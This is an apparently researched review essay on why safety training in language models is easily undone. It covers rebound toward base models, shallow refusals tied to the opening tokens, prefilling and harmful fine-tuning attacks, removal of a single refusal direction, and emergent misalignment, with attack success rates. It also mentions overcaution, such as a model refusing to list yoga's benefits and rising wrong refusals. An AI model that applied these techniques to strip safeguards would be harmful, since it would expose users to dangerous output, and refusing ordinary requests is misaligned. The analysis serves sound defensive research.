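Models trained on ten times as much safety data moved further from the base model, yet needed 24% fewer unsafe examples to return to it in one case and 35% fewer in the other. A higher starting point alone does not easily explain this. But the model trained on 1,000 safe examples needed almost as many unsafe ones to undo that training, which fits poorly with a definition of elasticity that requires the second dataset to be much smaller than the first.

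Stopping at a divergence of 0.01 also means we can't see what would have happened next. A model moving from safe to unsafe behaviour may pass close to the base model without tending to stay there. The 2024 attack by Qi, Panda and colleagues supports this possibility, since it left the Llama 2 chat model giving harmful answers more often than its base model did.

### Model size, pre-training and training method

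If elasticity comes from the amount of pre-training data, it should grow with that amount. Ji and colleagues tested this with TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released checkpoints from several points in pre-training. They also compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. With more pre-training or more parameters, the fall was faster at first and slower afterwards.

| Finding | Models | Safety data | Film reviews |
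|---|---|---|---|
| More positive training, faster fall | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer unsafe examples needed to approach the base model | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B | Yes | No |
| Stronger effect in larger models | Qwen, 0.5B to 7B | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger effect with 2 to 3 trillion pre-training tokens | TinyLlama | Yes | Yes |
| Trend from 0.1 to 1 trillion pre-training tokens | TinyLlama | No | Yes |
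| Rebound under four other training methods | Llama 2 7B | No | Yes |
| Size trend under DPO | Qwen1.5, 0.5B to 7B | No | Yes |
| Rebound with the order reversed | Qwen, 0.5B to 7B | No | Yes |

The result at 0.1 trillion pre-training tokens fits the theory poorly. The team saw a clear effect at 0.5 trillion tokens but almost none at 0.1 trillion, where the tone of the reviews barely changed as negative examples increased. The theorem requires much more pre-training data than fine-tuning data, but 0.1 trillion tokens already meets that condition, since it is about 33,000 times the size of 10,000 fine-tuning examples at roughly 300 tokens each. A simpler explanation is that a barely trained model learns slowly from any new data.

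The same reading may apply to model size. Larger models often learn more from each example, so they could pick up the negative data faster without any stronger pull towards pre-training. Ji and colleagues describe a stronger response to both positive and negative data as size increases. The resistance gaps show no comparable trend, since on Alpaca the average gap was smaller for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model than for the 7-billion one. TamperBench, the 2026 comparison of attacks, found no sign that larger models are better protected, but it measured how much damage the attacks did, not how quickly they did it.

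In these experiments, the Peking University team always used supervised fine-tuning for the positive training. They used PPO (a reinforcement learning method), DPO and two related preference methods, KTO and SimPO, only to train the models the other way. The results therefore show that several methods can undo supervised fine-tuning, but not that safety training done by reinforcement learning or DPO rebounds in the same way. The team's project page nevertheless presents the effect as independent of the training algorithm.

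Models also rebounded in the reversed runs, where they learned from unfavourable reviews first and favourable ones second, so rebound is not peculiar to positive data. This suggests that rebound is a general effect of undoing recent fine-tuning rather than one specific to safety training.

### Rebound and driving forces

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) studies rebound through the training updates, which the compression argument leaves out. It defines an alignment score, S, as the probability that a model's answer falls in a chosen "aligned" set, averaged over prompts. Depending on the experiment, the set contains safe answers, positive reviews or even bad advice. In practice, another model judges whether each answer belongs to the set.

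The calculation is easiest to follow when an answer is a single token. A supervised update raises each token's score according to its share of the training data and lowers it according to the probability the model already gives it. Let pᵢ be token i's share of the training data. Let aᵢ be its probability given that the model's answer is aligned, and bᵢ its probability given that the answer is not. If changing one token's score leaves the others alone (the "identity kernel" case), a small update with learning rate η changes the alignment score by about

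ΔS = η S(1 − S) × [Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) − S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²].

Huang and colleagues call the first sum the driving force. It is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. The remaining terms are the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current predictions. The sum of squares Σ aᵢ² is the chance that two aligned answers drawn at random are the same, so it measures how little the aligned answers vary.

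Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its harmful answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If it always refuses in the same way, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If its refusals are also spread evenly over ten possibilities, the force is only −0.08. The update lowers common answers the most, so it reduces refusals more in a model that always refuses in the same way.

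Real models produce many tokens, so the full formula adds up the effects over token positions. It also includes a kernel, K, which measures how strongly training in one context affects predictions in another. The team assumes that the relative pattern of these effects stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

The formula for the "rebound force" has no term for the base model or its training data, although the name suggests a pull towards an earlier state. In the identity-kernel case, the force is zero when S equals Σ bᵢ² / (Σ aᵢ² + Σ bᵢ²), whatever the model's history. This balance point is 50% when aligned and non-aligned answers are equally varied, and about 9% when there are one refusal and ten harmful answers. There is no general reason for either figure to match the base model's rate. The rebound force also cancels against the driving force when the training data match the model's own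 output, so it acts only when the model is trained on something different.

Huang and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both easier to reverse, but this depends on whether the change is measured in log-odds or percentage points. The expression in square brackets is the change in the log-odds of an aligned answer, and its rebound part grows as S approaches either extreme. The change in S itself is that expression multiplied by S(1 − S), which shrinks near the extremes. In the example with a single refusal, the rebound force lowers S about eight times more slowly at 99% than at 90%. The formula therefore does not imply that a model with more safety training will always lose percentage points faster at the start.

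### The effect of narrow training data

The prediction about narrowness is easier to test. Huang and colleagues took the harmful requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had published in 2023 and paired them with four sets of safe answers, from narrowest to most varied:

- one fixed refusal for every request
- a random choice from ten stock refusals
- safe answers written by the model Qwen3-8B
- the same answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic or technical

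They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on each set, then on either unsafe answers or ordinary Alpaca data. To avoid interference from earlier safety training, they used base models that had received only a short warm-up on Alpaca. Alpaca has little to do with safety, so they expected it to produce a weak driving force and make the rebound force easier to see.

Models trained on narrower sets started with lower safety rates. They also lost safety faster than more broadly trained models with the same safety rate, whether they were fine-tuned on unsafe answers or on Alpaca. This could help explain why damage from harmless data varies so much between studies, since a model taught mostly stock refusals would be more vulnerable.

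However, the four sets differ in more than variety. A stock refusal is short and contains little about the request, while a written answer may explain the danger or offer a safe alternative. The experiment therefore does not show whether the benefit came from variety, length or content. The team also did not measure the two forces, which involve quantities too large to compute for models of this size. The team describes the results as consistent with the theory rather than as a direct measurement.

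### Trained-in misbehaviour is unstable too

Bad behaviour instilled by training can also fade quickly under further training, which suggests that working against pre-training may not be the only reason safety training is fragile. Huang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. They trained models on 8,192 examples of incorrect or harmful advice, then on good advice, and measured misbehaviour on 44 unrelated prompts. The misalignment rate fell sharply within a few updates of the second stage.

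The opposite experiment undid safety training just as easily. In both experiments, models quickly returned to their baseline no matter how long the first stage lasted. This supports the broad claim that models rebound, but it does not clearly support the stronger claim that more training makes them rebound faster.

A few updates can apparently remove recent fine-tuning whether it made the model better or worse. This symmetry is compatible with elasticity, because a base model that has never seen the bad advice is not broadly misaligned, but it counts against the idea that safety is unusually fragile.

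Emergent misalignment can also be used to test whether misbehaviour is a return to the base model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to pre-trained models and to assistants fine-tuned on narrow bad data. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the harmlessness scores of all seven fine-tuned models differed significantly from those of the pre-trained models. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, so one set accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. The pre-trained model seems to have some influence on which questions get harmful answers, but most of the pattern comes from elsewhere.

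### Traces that remain after behaviour has returned

A model can behave like its base model and still make different predictions. Huang and colleagues looked for such differences in a three-stage experiment. They trained a model one way, trained it the other way until its behaviour matched the baseline, and then repeated the original training. The match had to be within half a percentage point for safety and film reviews, and within three points for misalignment, where scores are noisier because there are few prompts.

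The models relearned the original behaviour faster when the first stage had been longer, even though they all began the third stage with nearly the same score. The team calls this rehearsal priming. It appeared for safety, for misalignment, and for film reviews in both directions. Very little training may therefore be needed to bring back misbehaviour that seems to be gone, or to restore refusals that a model has lost.

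Before the third stage, the team also measured Gemma 2 2B's average per-token log-probability on the first-stage data. Values closer to zero mean better prediction and compression. The figures below are averages over the three runs.

| First-stage data | Base model | After 128 steps | After 256 | After 512 | After 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
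| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Bad advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

The columns give the length of the first stage, but every measurement was taken after the second stage had brought behaviour back to baseline. None of the models had returned to the base model's value. After 1,024 steps of safety training and the second stage, a model that behaved no more safely than the base model still gave each token of the safe answers about 40% more probability, on a geometric average. This is equivalent to compressing the answers to about 1.5 bits per token instead of 2.0. Longer first stages left a larger difference from the base model in every run for safety and reviews, while the figures for bad advice were noisier.

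This is evidence against simple reversion on the theory's own measure, compression. If the second stage had returned the model to its pre-trained distribution, the model would have compressed the safe answers about as well as the base model does, however long the first stage was. A pull towards pre-training could still be one of the causes, as Huang and colleagues allow, but it cannot explain differences that depend on the training in between.

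Their explanation is that behaviour can return while the distribution within each kind of answer stays changed. Suppose a base model refuses half the time, with curt refusals. Training first teaches it to refuse more often and to give reasons, and later training brings the refusal rate back to half. The remaining refusals may still include reasons. The alignment score is the same as before, but more safety training would have less to change. In the formula, the leftover differences in aᵢ and bᵢ make the driving force stronger when the original data are used again.

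Some of the trace may come from what negative and positive reviews have in common, since learning this from negative reviews could improve a model's predictions of positive ones. Models with a longer first stage may also have needed a longer second stage to reach the baseline, and so learned more of this shared material. Training a model on only the second stage would show how much of the trace comes from that stage. This objection is weaker for the safety data, because the safe answers came from Qwen3-8B and the unsafe ones from BeaverTails, though the two stages still shared their prompts.

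The near-complete return that Ji and colleagues measured may be compatible with these traces. Ji's team stopped training when the divergence from the base model was small, whereas Huang and colleagues stopped when behaviour matched. Matching behaviour is easier, and it is also what most safety tests check. Huang and colleagues therefore advise against judging a model's alignment by its behaviour alone.

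They limit their theory to supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data and leave DPO and reinforcement learning for later work. They say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale. Their stable-kernel assumption does not cover pre-training, so the theory can describe how a model moves away from a fine-tuned state but not how pre-training formed the state the model is supposed to return to.

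## Safety that lies in the first few output tokens

Elasticity explains fragile safety by the volume of a model's earlier training. The shallow-alignment account, which Qi and colleagues proposed in June 2024 and published at ICLR 2025, focuses instead on how an answer begins. There is strong evidence that the beginning matters, but it is much less clear that this is why refusals are so easy to remove, because models that learn to refuse further into an answer can also lose that ability quickly.

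### Format and position

The idea is related to the older superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues put forward in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a little training should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and perhaps a little more could reverse the change.

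The hypothesis is hard to test because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a capability and what counts as a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a measure from algorithmic information theory to address this, roughly the length of the program needed to get a given performance from a given model. The pre-trained versions of two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, could already reach strong performance, but reaching their best performance took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. That is a lot of information for a supposedly superficial change, although these results concern task performance, not refusals.

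Qi and colleagues say a model has shallow safety alignment if safety training changed the base model's predictions mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to start a basic refusal. With deep safety alignment, their term for the alternative, the model can still return to a refusal after a harmful beginning.

The older hypothesis is about what alignment teaches, and the newer one is about where in an answer the change appears. Either could be true without the other. Training might change only a model's style but do so in every sentence, or it might suppress an ability by changing only the first word of an answer.

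Early concentration also occurs outside safety. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that in answers to ordinary questions, most of what alignment adds is in the first few tokens, and much of it is stylistic. In one example, an answer that opens with "To find" goes on to work through the problem methodically.

### How one token can block an answer

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. For a request x and a harmful answer h with first token h₁,

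P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model has probability 0 of producing the first token of a harmful answer, but probability 1 of producing the rest once that token is in place. The model never gives this answer on its own. But training has not changed the probability of the rest, so anyone who supplies the first token gets the whole answer.

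As a less extreme example, suppose shallow safety training lowers the probability of h₁ from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes nothing else, making the answer 500 times less likely. Deeper training could achieve the same reduction by lowering the probability of every token in a 100-token answer by about 6%. The two models would get the same score on a test that only counts harmful answers to plain requests. But if an attacker supplies the first five tokens of the answer, the shallow model is as likely to complete it as it was before safety training, while the deep one is still about 370 times less likely to do so.

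### What the argument needs

Qi and colleagues use shallowness to explain several weaknesses at once, including some that involve no further training. To explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, the argument needs four claims:

- Safety training changes predictions mostly over the first few tokens of an answer.
- The opening decides whether the rest of the answer is harmful.
- Fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the opening.
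- Refusals that reached further into the answer would be harder to remove.

The last claim is easy to overlook. Without it, the others describe how refusals disappear but not why so little training is enough.

### Where safety training changes predictions

To find where safety training changes a model's output, Qi and colleagues paired each of their 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer from a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that had lost its safeguards. They measured the KL divergence of the safety-trained model from its base model at each token of those answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. They describe safety training as using most of its KL "budget" on these first tokens.

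The budget metaphor goes slightly beyond what was measured. The divergence between two models over whole answers is a sum over token positions, averaged over the answers the trained model would write. A safety-trained model almost never writes these harmful answers, so its divergence along them uses almost none of the budget. The measurement does show that training changed predictions inside a harmful answer comparatively little, which is enough for the argument.

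The divergence later in an answer is smaller, but it is not zero. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports values for Llama 3.1 8B of about 1.8 at the start of an answer, falling to about 0.5. In a 300-token answer, five tokens at 1.8 would contribute 9 and the other 295 at 0.5 would contribute about 148. This calculation is crude because the real curve falls gradually, but it shows that later tokens can account for most of the total divergence even when the divergence per token is highest at the start.

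Much of the later difference is probably style. The tokens that safety training most often made less likely were mainly punctuation, formatting and common words. But a decoding experiment by Bach and colleagues suggests that some of it concerns safety. Whenever a token was more likely under the base model than under the chat model, they lowered its score in proportion to the gap, which exaggerates the difference training made. They then supplied four tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The adjustment cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, and eight of the nine scores on other tests moved by less than 1.5 points.

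Exaggerating a difference can produce refusals only if the difference already points towards refusal. Safety training therefore seems to have affected Llama 3.1's responses past the opening, but too weakly to change the outcome by itself. Four tokens is not very deep, so the experiment doesn't show how far the effect extends.

### Why the change gathers at the beginning

Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to the training data. People who write example answers do not naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once those answers reliably open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalise.

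Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose another mechanism that would operate even when training covers whole answers. They call it autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue whatever it has begun. Formally, a base model has this property on a dataset if, for every answer and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model assigns each next token a probability above 1 − ε.

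Training has little effect on tokens that the model already predicts with high probability, because the gradient of −log p with respect to the model's output scores shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. Training on refusals therefore mostly changes predictions for the first tokens, which the base model considered unlikely, and barely changes them for the later ones, which are predictable after "I cannot". DPO also trains on a complete rejected harmful answer, but the later tokens of that answer are predictable too, so training hardly lowers their probability. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if the total amount of training is small enough, predictions after t_c stay close to those of the base model throughout.

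Real language fits the theorem only loosely. Any answer satisfies the definition if t_c is placed after the last token, so the definition is meaningful only if t_c comes early. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but then levelled off at around 0.5. When ε is 0.5, every probability distribution satisfies the proof's bound on how strongly late predictions respond to training, so the bound is uninformative. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the property.

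This doesn't contradict the informal explanation that later tokens contribute less to training because they are more predictable than early ones. That explanation isn't specific to safety, which fits the similar pattern on ordinary questions.

Bach and colleagues propose instead that training signals weaken at later positions because those positions depend on a longer context. This explanation is less convincing. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the loss on every token passes back through the same number of layers, whatever the token's position. To detect incomplete training, they mainly count the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. But safety training made those tokens less likely, so the count measures how much the training changed rather than how much it left unchanged.

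### Whether the opening decides the rest

Safety-trained models of the Llama 2 generation usually began their refusals with the same few words. On the 330 requests, the Llama 2 7B chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with openings like these and let the models continue.

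| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These base models had received no safety training, but text that begins as a refusal commonly continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect just by making the model begin its response with a refusal.

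The reverse experiment is prefilling, in which someone other than the model writes the start of its answer. The Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and to 57.0% when the first 40 were. The opening therefore has a large effect but doesn't fully determine the answer, since even with 40 harmful tokens in place the chat model gave harmful answers less often than the base model did with no prefilling (68.6%).

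Qi and colleagues then tried to make safety deeper with what they call recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, which the model learns to produce from that point. They set k to zero half the time and otherwise chose it at random from 1 to 100. The text breaks off mid-sentence to refuse, so neither people nor models would normally write it. The team trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier answers to them to keep it useful.

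This cut the success rate of prefilling attacks with 5 to 40 harmful tokens from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model also diverged more from the base model at later token positions, as intended, while its win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Lyu and colleagues trained the same chat model on plain refusals, on recovery examples, or on refusals interrupted by a harmful fragment. They then tested two attacks, which place harmful text either at the start of an answer or partway through a refusal. The ranges below cover fragments of 25 to 100 tokens.

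| Further training | Attack success, harmful text at the start | Attack success, harmful text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery examples | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Interrupted refusals | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Additional plain refusals gave little protection, so recovery examples help because of their form. But the model that learned to recover from a bad start was noticeably worse at recovering when a response turned bad later on. A safe opening, even a long one, does not guarantee a safe answer. This evidence suggests that the weakness is the model's tendency to continue whatever text came before, and that the opening is only the most common place where a response becomes safe or unsafe.

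Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found strong evidence that models that fail to stop partway through a harmful answer still detect that the text is harmful but continue anyway. They interrupted answers at various depths, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and read the model's activations at that point. A simple linear classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. The same method worked less well on the activations at the last word the model had written.

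Inserting the marker also made the models refuse more often. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue no more than 1.3% of the time. With the marker and no other change, it refused 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the set of requests. A version trained on recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time without the marker. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the marker. With the marker, it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

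The classifier alone would prove little, since a model could learn in pre-training to represent the difference between harmful and harmless text and never use it. Zhang and colleagues call this recognition "innate", but they tested only models that had already had later training, so their results don't show which stage produced it. The return of refusals is stronger evidence, and suggests that safety training ties the decision to refuse to the start of a turn, with no later check unless something triggers one.

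### Models that deliberate first

Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, so their first few tokens are not the start of the reply. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this by instructing a chat model to assess what the user wants, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct decisions in long conversations, where attackers often spread a harmful request over several messages.

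The KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after this training, under the same instructions, was spread across the assessment. It peaked around the decision rather than at the first tokens, then faded. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe accordingly, and forcing a refusal produced a safe reply every time, even in the model without this training. When the training kept the assessment but left out the decision, the model did worse against human attackers than the original model had.

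So the change moved to a different position but still centred on a short stretch of text that determines what follows. This fits Lyu and colleagues' account better than a literal reading of "the first few tokens". That stretch matters wherever it falls, and in a model that answers at once it happens to be the opening.

Committing to a decision earlier also led to more wrong refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe replies in the multi-turn tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but the rate of wrong refusals on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. These tests covered attacks in conversation, so they don't show whether an explicit decision survives fine-tuning any better than a refusal prefix does. Reasoning also does not protect a model once it has started to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss refused nearly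 every request without a prefill, but less than 10% after a 25-token harmful prefill.

### How fine-tuning acts on the opening

Qi and colleagues attacked the Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples, which took only six updates, and tracked the training at each token position. At the first few tokens of the harmful answers, the loss started much higher than at later tokens, the gradients were larger, and the model's predictions changed the most.

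We would expect fine-tuning on harmful answers to change the first few tokens most, whether or not those tokens are the reason safety training is easily undone. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal assigns a very low probability to the start of a harmful answer, but a much higher one to the tokens that follow that start. The mechanism that concentrates safety training at the beginning would concentrate the reverse training there too.

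A second intervention tests the cause more directly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models with a loss that limits how far each token's prediction can move from that of the original chat model:

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(P(yₜ)/P₀(yₜ))).

Here P(yₜ) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the t-th token of the training answer, P₀(yₜ) is the original chat model's probability for the same token, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both probabilities are conditional on the request and the earlier tokens. βₜ sets how tight the limit is at position t.

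The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight of 2/(1 + r^βₜ), where r is the ratio P(yₜ)/P₀(yₜ). At the start of training, r and the weight are both 1 for any β. Once the token has become ten times more likely, the weight is 0.89 for β = 0.1, 0.48 for β = 0.5 and 0.02 for β = 2. A high β therefore lets a token's probability rise a little and then nearly stops it from rising further. This severely limits the start of a harmful answer, which may need to become thousands of times more likely before the model will produce it. It matters less for an answer that was already fairly likely.

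Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also tried using the same β for every token. The table gives results for the Llama 2 7B chat model, including its accuracy after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Fine-tuning loss | Attack success after 100 harmful examples | Attack success after persona conversations | GSM8K accuracy |
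|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 79.5% | 41.7% |
| Tight limit on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 8.1% | 37.4% |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |

After training on harmful examples, attack success was 4.6% with a tight limit on the first five tokens and 86.2% with β = 0.1 everywhere. The limit on every token after the fifth was the same in both runs, so changes at the first five positions were clearly necessary for this attack to work. All the limited runs also began with small updates, which accounts for part of the benefit. A tight limit everywhere was safer still, but the model then learned almost no mathematics.

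The rest of the model may not have stayed safe. The limit is loose after the fifth token, so the model could have learned a good deal about how to continue a harmful answer while remaining unable to start one. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer after this kind of fine-tuning would test this. There is also no run with the limit loose at the start and tight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether constraining later positions would have blocked the attack equally well.

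*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that some fine-tuning attacks succeed while leaving the opening refusal intact. Changes to the opening therefore explain how the best-known fine-tuning attacks work, but not how all of them do.

For harmless data, the claim is more speculative. Chat models learn to begin helpful answers with set phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many task datasets go straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues found that this mismatch produces large gradients at the first few tokens, and they suggest that the resulting updates also disturb refusals, because refusals begin at the same positions. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since fine-tuning on a set of dialogue summaries raised attack success to 22.1% after ten updates, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%. But many other things are also largest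 early in training, so timing alone does not show that changes to the first few tokens are the cause.

### Whether deeper safety lasts longer

If refusals are fragile because they are shallow, deeper refusals should survive fine-tuning better. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their recovery-trained model and the original chat model in the same way, using the ordinary loss.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, original chat model | Attack success, recovery-trained model |
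|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Persona conversations | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |

The accidental damage from harmless data almost disappeared, which supports the account. The gain against deliberate attacks was much smaller. Prefilling had almost stopped working on this model, but after training on 100 harmful examples it still gave harmful answers to more than half the requests. If shallowness were the only reason safety training is fragile, removing most of it should have helped more.

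Even the gain may not come from depth. The recovery-trained model was also trained for ten passes on 256 extra safety examples, and about half the time these were plain refusals with no harmful beginning. No comparison model was trained on only the plain refusals before the fine-tuning attacks. Lyu and colleagues' comparison shows that plain refusals do not help against prefilling, but they could still help against fine-tuning if extra safety training of any kind takes more fine-tuning to undo.

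Zhang and colleagues' results fit the account less well. They fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B on Alpaca, the harmless instruction dataset. After only 50 updates, its refusal rate following 100 tokens of a harmful answer had dropped from 90% to 10%. The good results on harmless data in the table come from a different test, in which Qi and colleagues asked harmful questions and let the model answer from the beginning, while Zhang and colleagues started the model deep inside a harmful answer. The models and datasets differ too, but both results make sense if harmless fine-tuning preserves refusal at the start of an answer and removes the ability to recover later. If so, safety that extends beyond the first few tokens is one of the more fragile things that safety training can add.

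Deep refusals have other gaps. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines recovery examples with changes to the model's internal activations, and describes recovery examples alone as less effective against attacks that the training did not anticipate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one automated method of rewording requests succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma model and 92% against the original.

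After fine-tuning, the models' activations still separated harmful text from harmless text, but their replies no longer depended on the difference. The classifier that reads Gemma's activations still detected over 99% of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens after 1,000 updates on Alpaca. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, detection was about 90% for Gemma and nearly complete for Llama 2. Making replies independent of this distinction may take far less training than erasing it from the activations, which would help explain why a few examples are enough to undo safety training, wherever in the answer the refusal used to begin.

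More generally, extending refusals beyond the first few tokens may not make them harder to undo, because a language model uses the same weights at every position. If one small change to those weights produces refusals at 100 positions, one small change can remove them all. Safety would then depend on a small, perhaps low-rank, change to the weights, and counting the tokens that change affects cannot measure its size.

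## Safety that rests on a few directions or weights

On the low-rank account, safety training makes only a small change inside a model, so another small change might undo it, however many tokens the refusals cover. It is well established that removing one direction from the activations, or a few percent of the weights, can nearly eliminate refusals in many open-weight models. Whether fine-tuning removes refusals the same way is much less clear. When one team froze the weights that seemed to matter most for safety and fine-tuned the rest, most of the refusals still disappeared.

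### Activations, weights and updates

People use "low-rank" loosely for three different claims, which concern activations, weights and training updates.

One claim is that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations. An activation is a vector of several thousand numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful request produces the activation (2, 1). The activation extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along the refusal direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in that direction. If the model refuses only when this component is large, it will now answer.

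One claim is that safety depends on a small share of the entries in the model's weight matrices. Another is that the change made by safety training (the weights after it minus the weights before it) has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. A low-rank update can still change every weight. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9) has rank one because every row is a multiple of the first, but none of its entries is zero. An update that changes few weights can also have a high rank. A 3 × 3 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only three non-zero entries but has rank three. A rank-one update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes only 8,192 numbers to describe, although the matrix has about 16.8 million entries.

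If safety training changes a layer's activations along one direction, that does not necessarily mean its weight update has low rank. Suppose training adds the 3×3 identity matrix to a layer's weights, and every harmful request reaches that layer as roughly (1, 0, 0). The layer's output on harmful requests then changes by about (1, 0, 0), a single direction, even though the update has rank three.

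### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In every model they found a direction, separating the average activation on harmful requests from the average on harmless ones, that suppressed refusals when removed and produced them when added. Removing it reduced the share of harmful requests that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused from 95% to 1%. When the researchers added the direction to a Gemma model, it declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

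The altered models scored about the same as the originals on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, although Qwen 7B and Yi 34B did worse on some. On TruthfulQA, however, all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. The team attributes this drop to the test's many questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

Results on a second test set complicate the idea that one direction accounts for all refusal. The team measured how often the attack succeeded on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation).

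| Model with the direction removed | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama 2 system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, restored most of the safe behaviour lost when the direction was removed. This could not have happened if the direction were the only route to a safe answer, so Llama 2 seems to have another way of declining that written instructions can still trigger. The same prompt made little difference to the Qwen models, so its wording is not the whole explanation.

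The direction also seems to exist before safety training. When Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless requests through four base models, only the harmful ones produced activations that lined up with the chat model's refusal direction. They conclude that safety training uses a representation already formed in pre-training. This would help explain why a little training is enough to install refusals, and perhaps why a little is enough to remove them, since only the link between the representation and the reply has to change.

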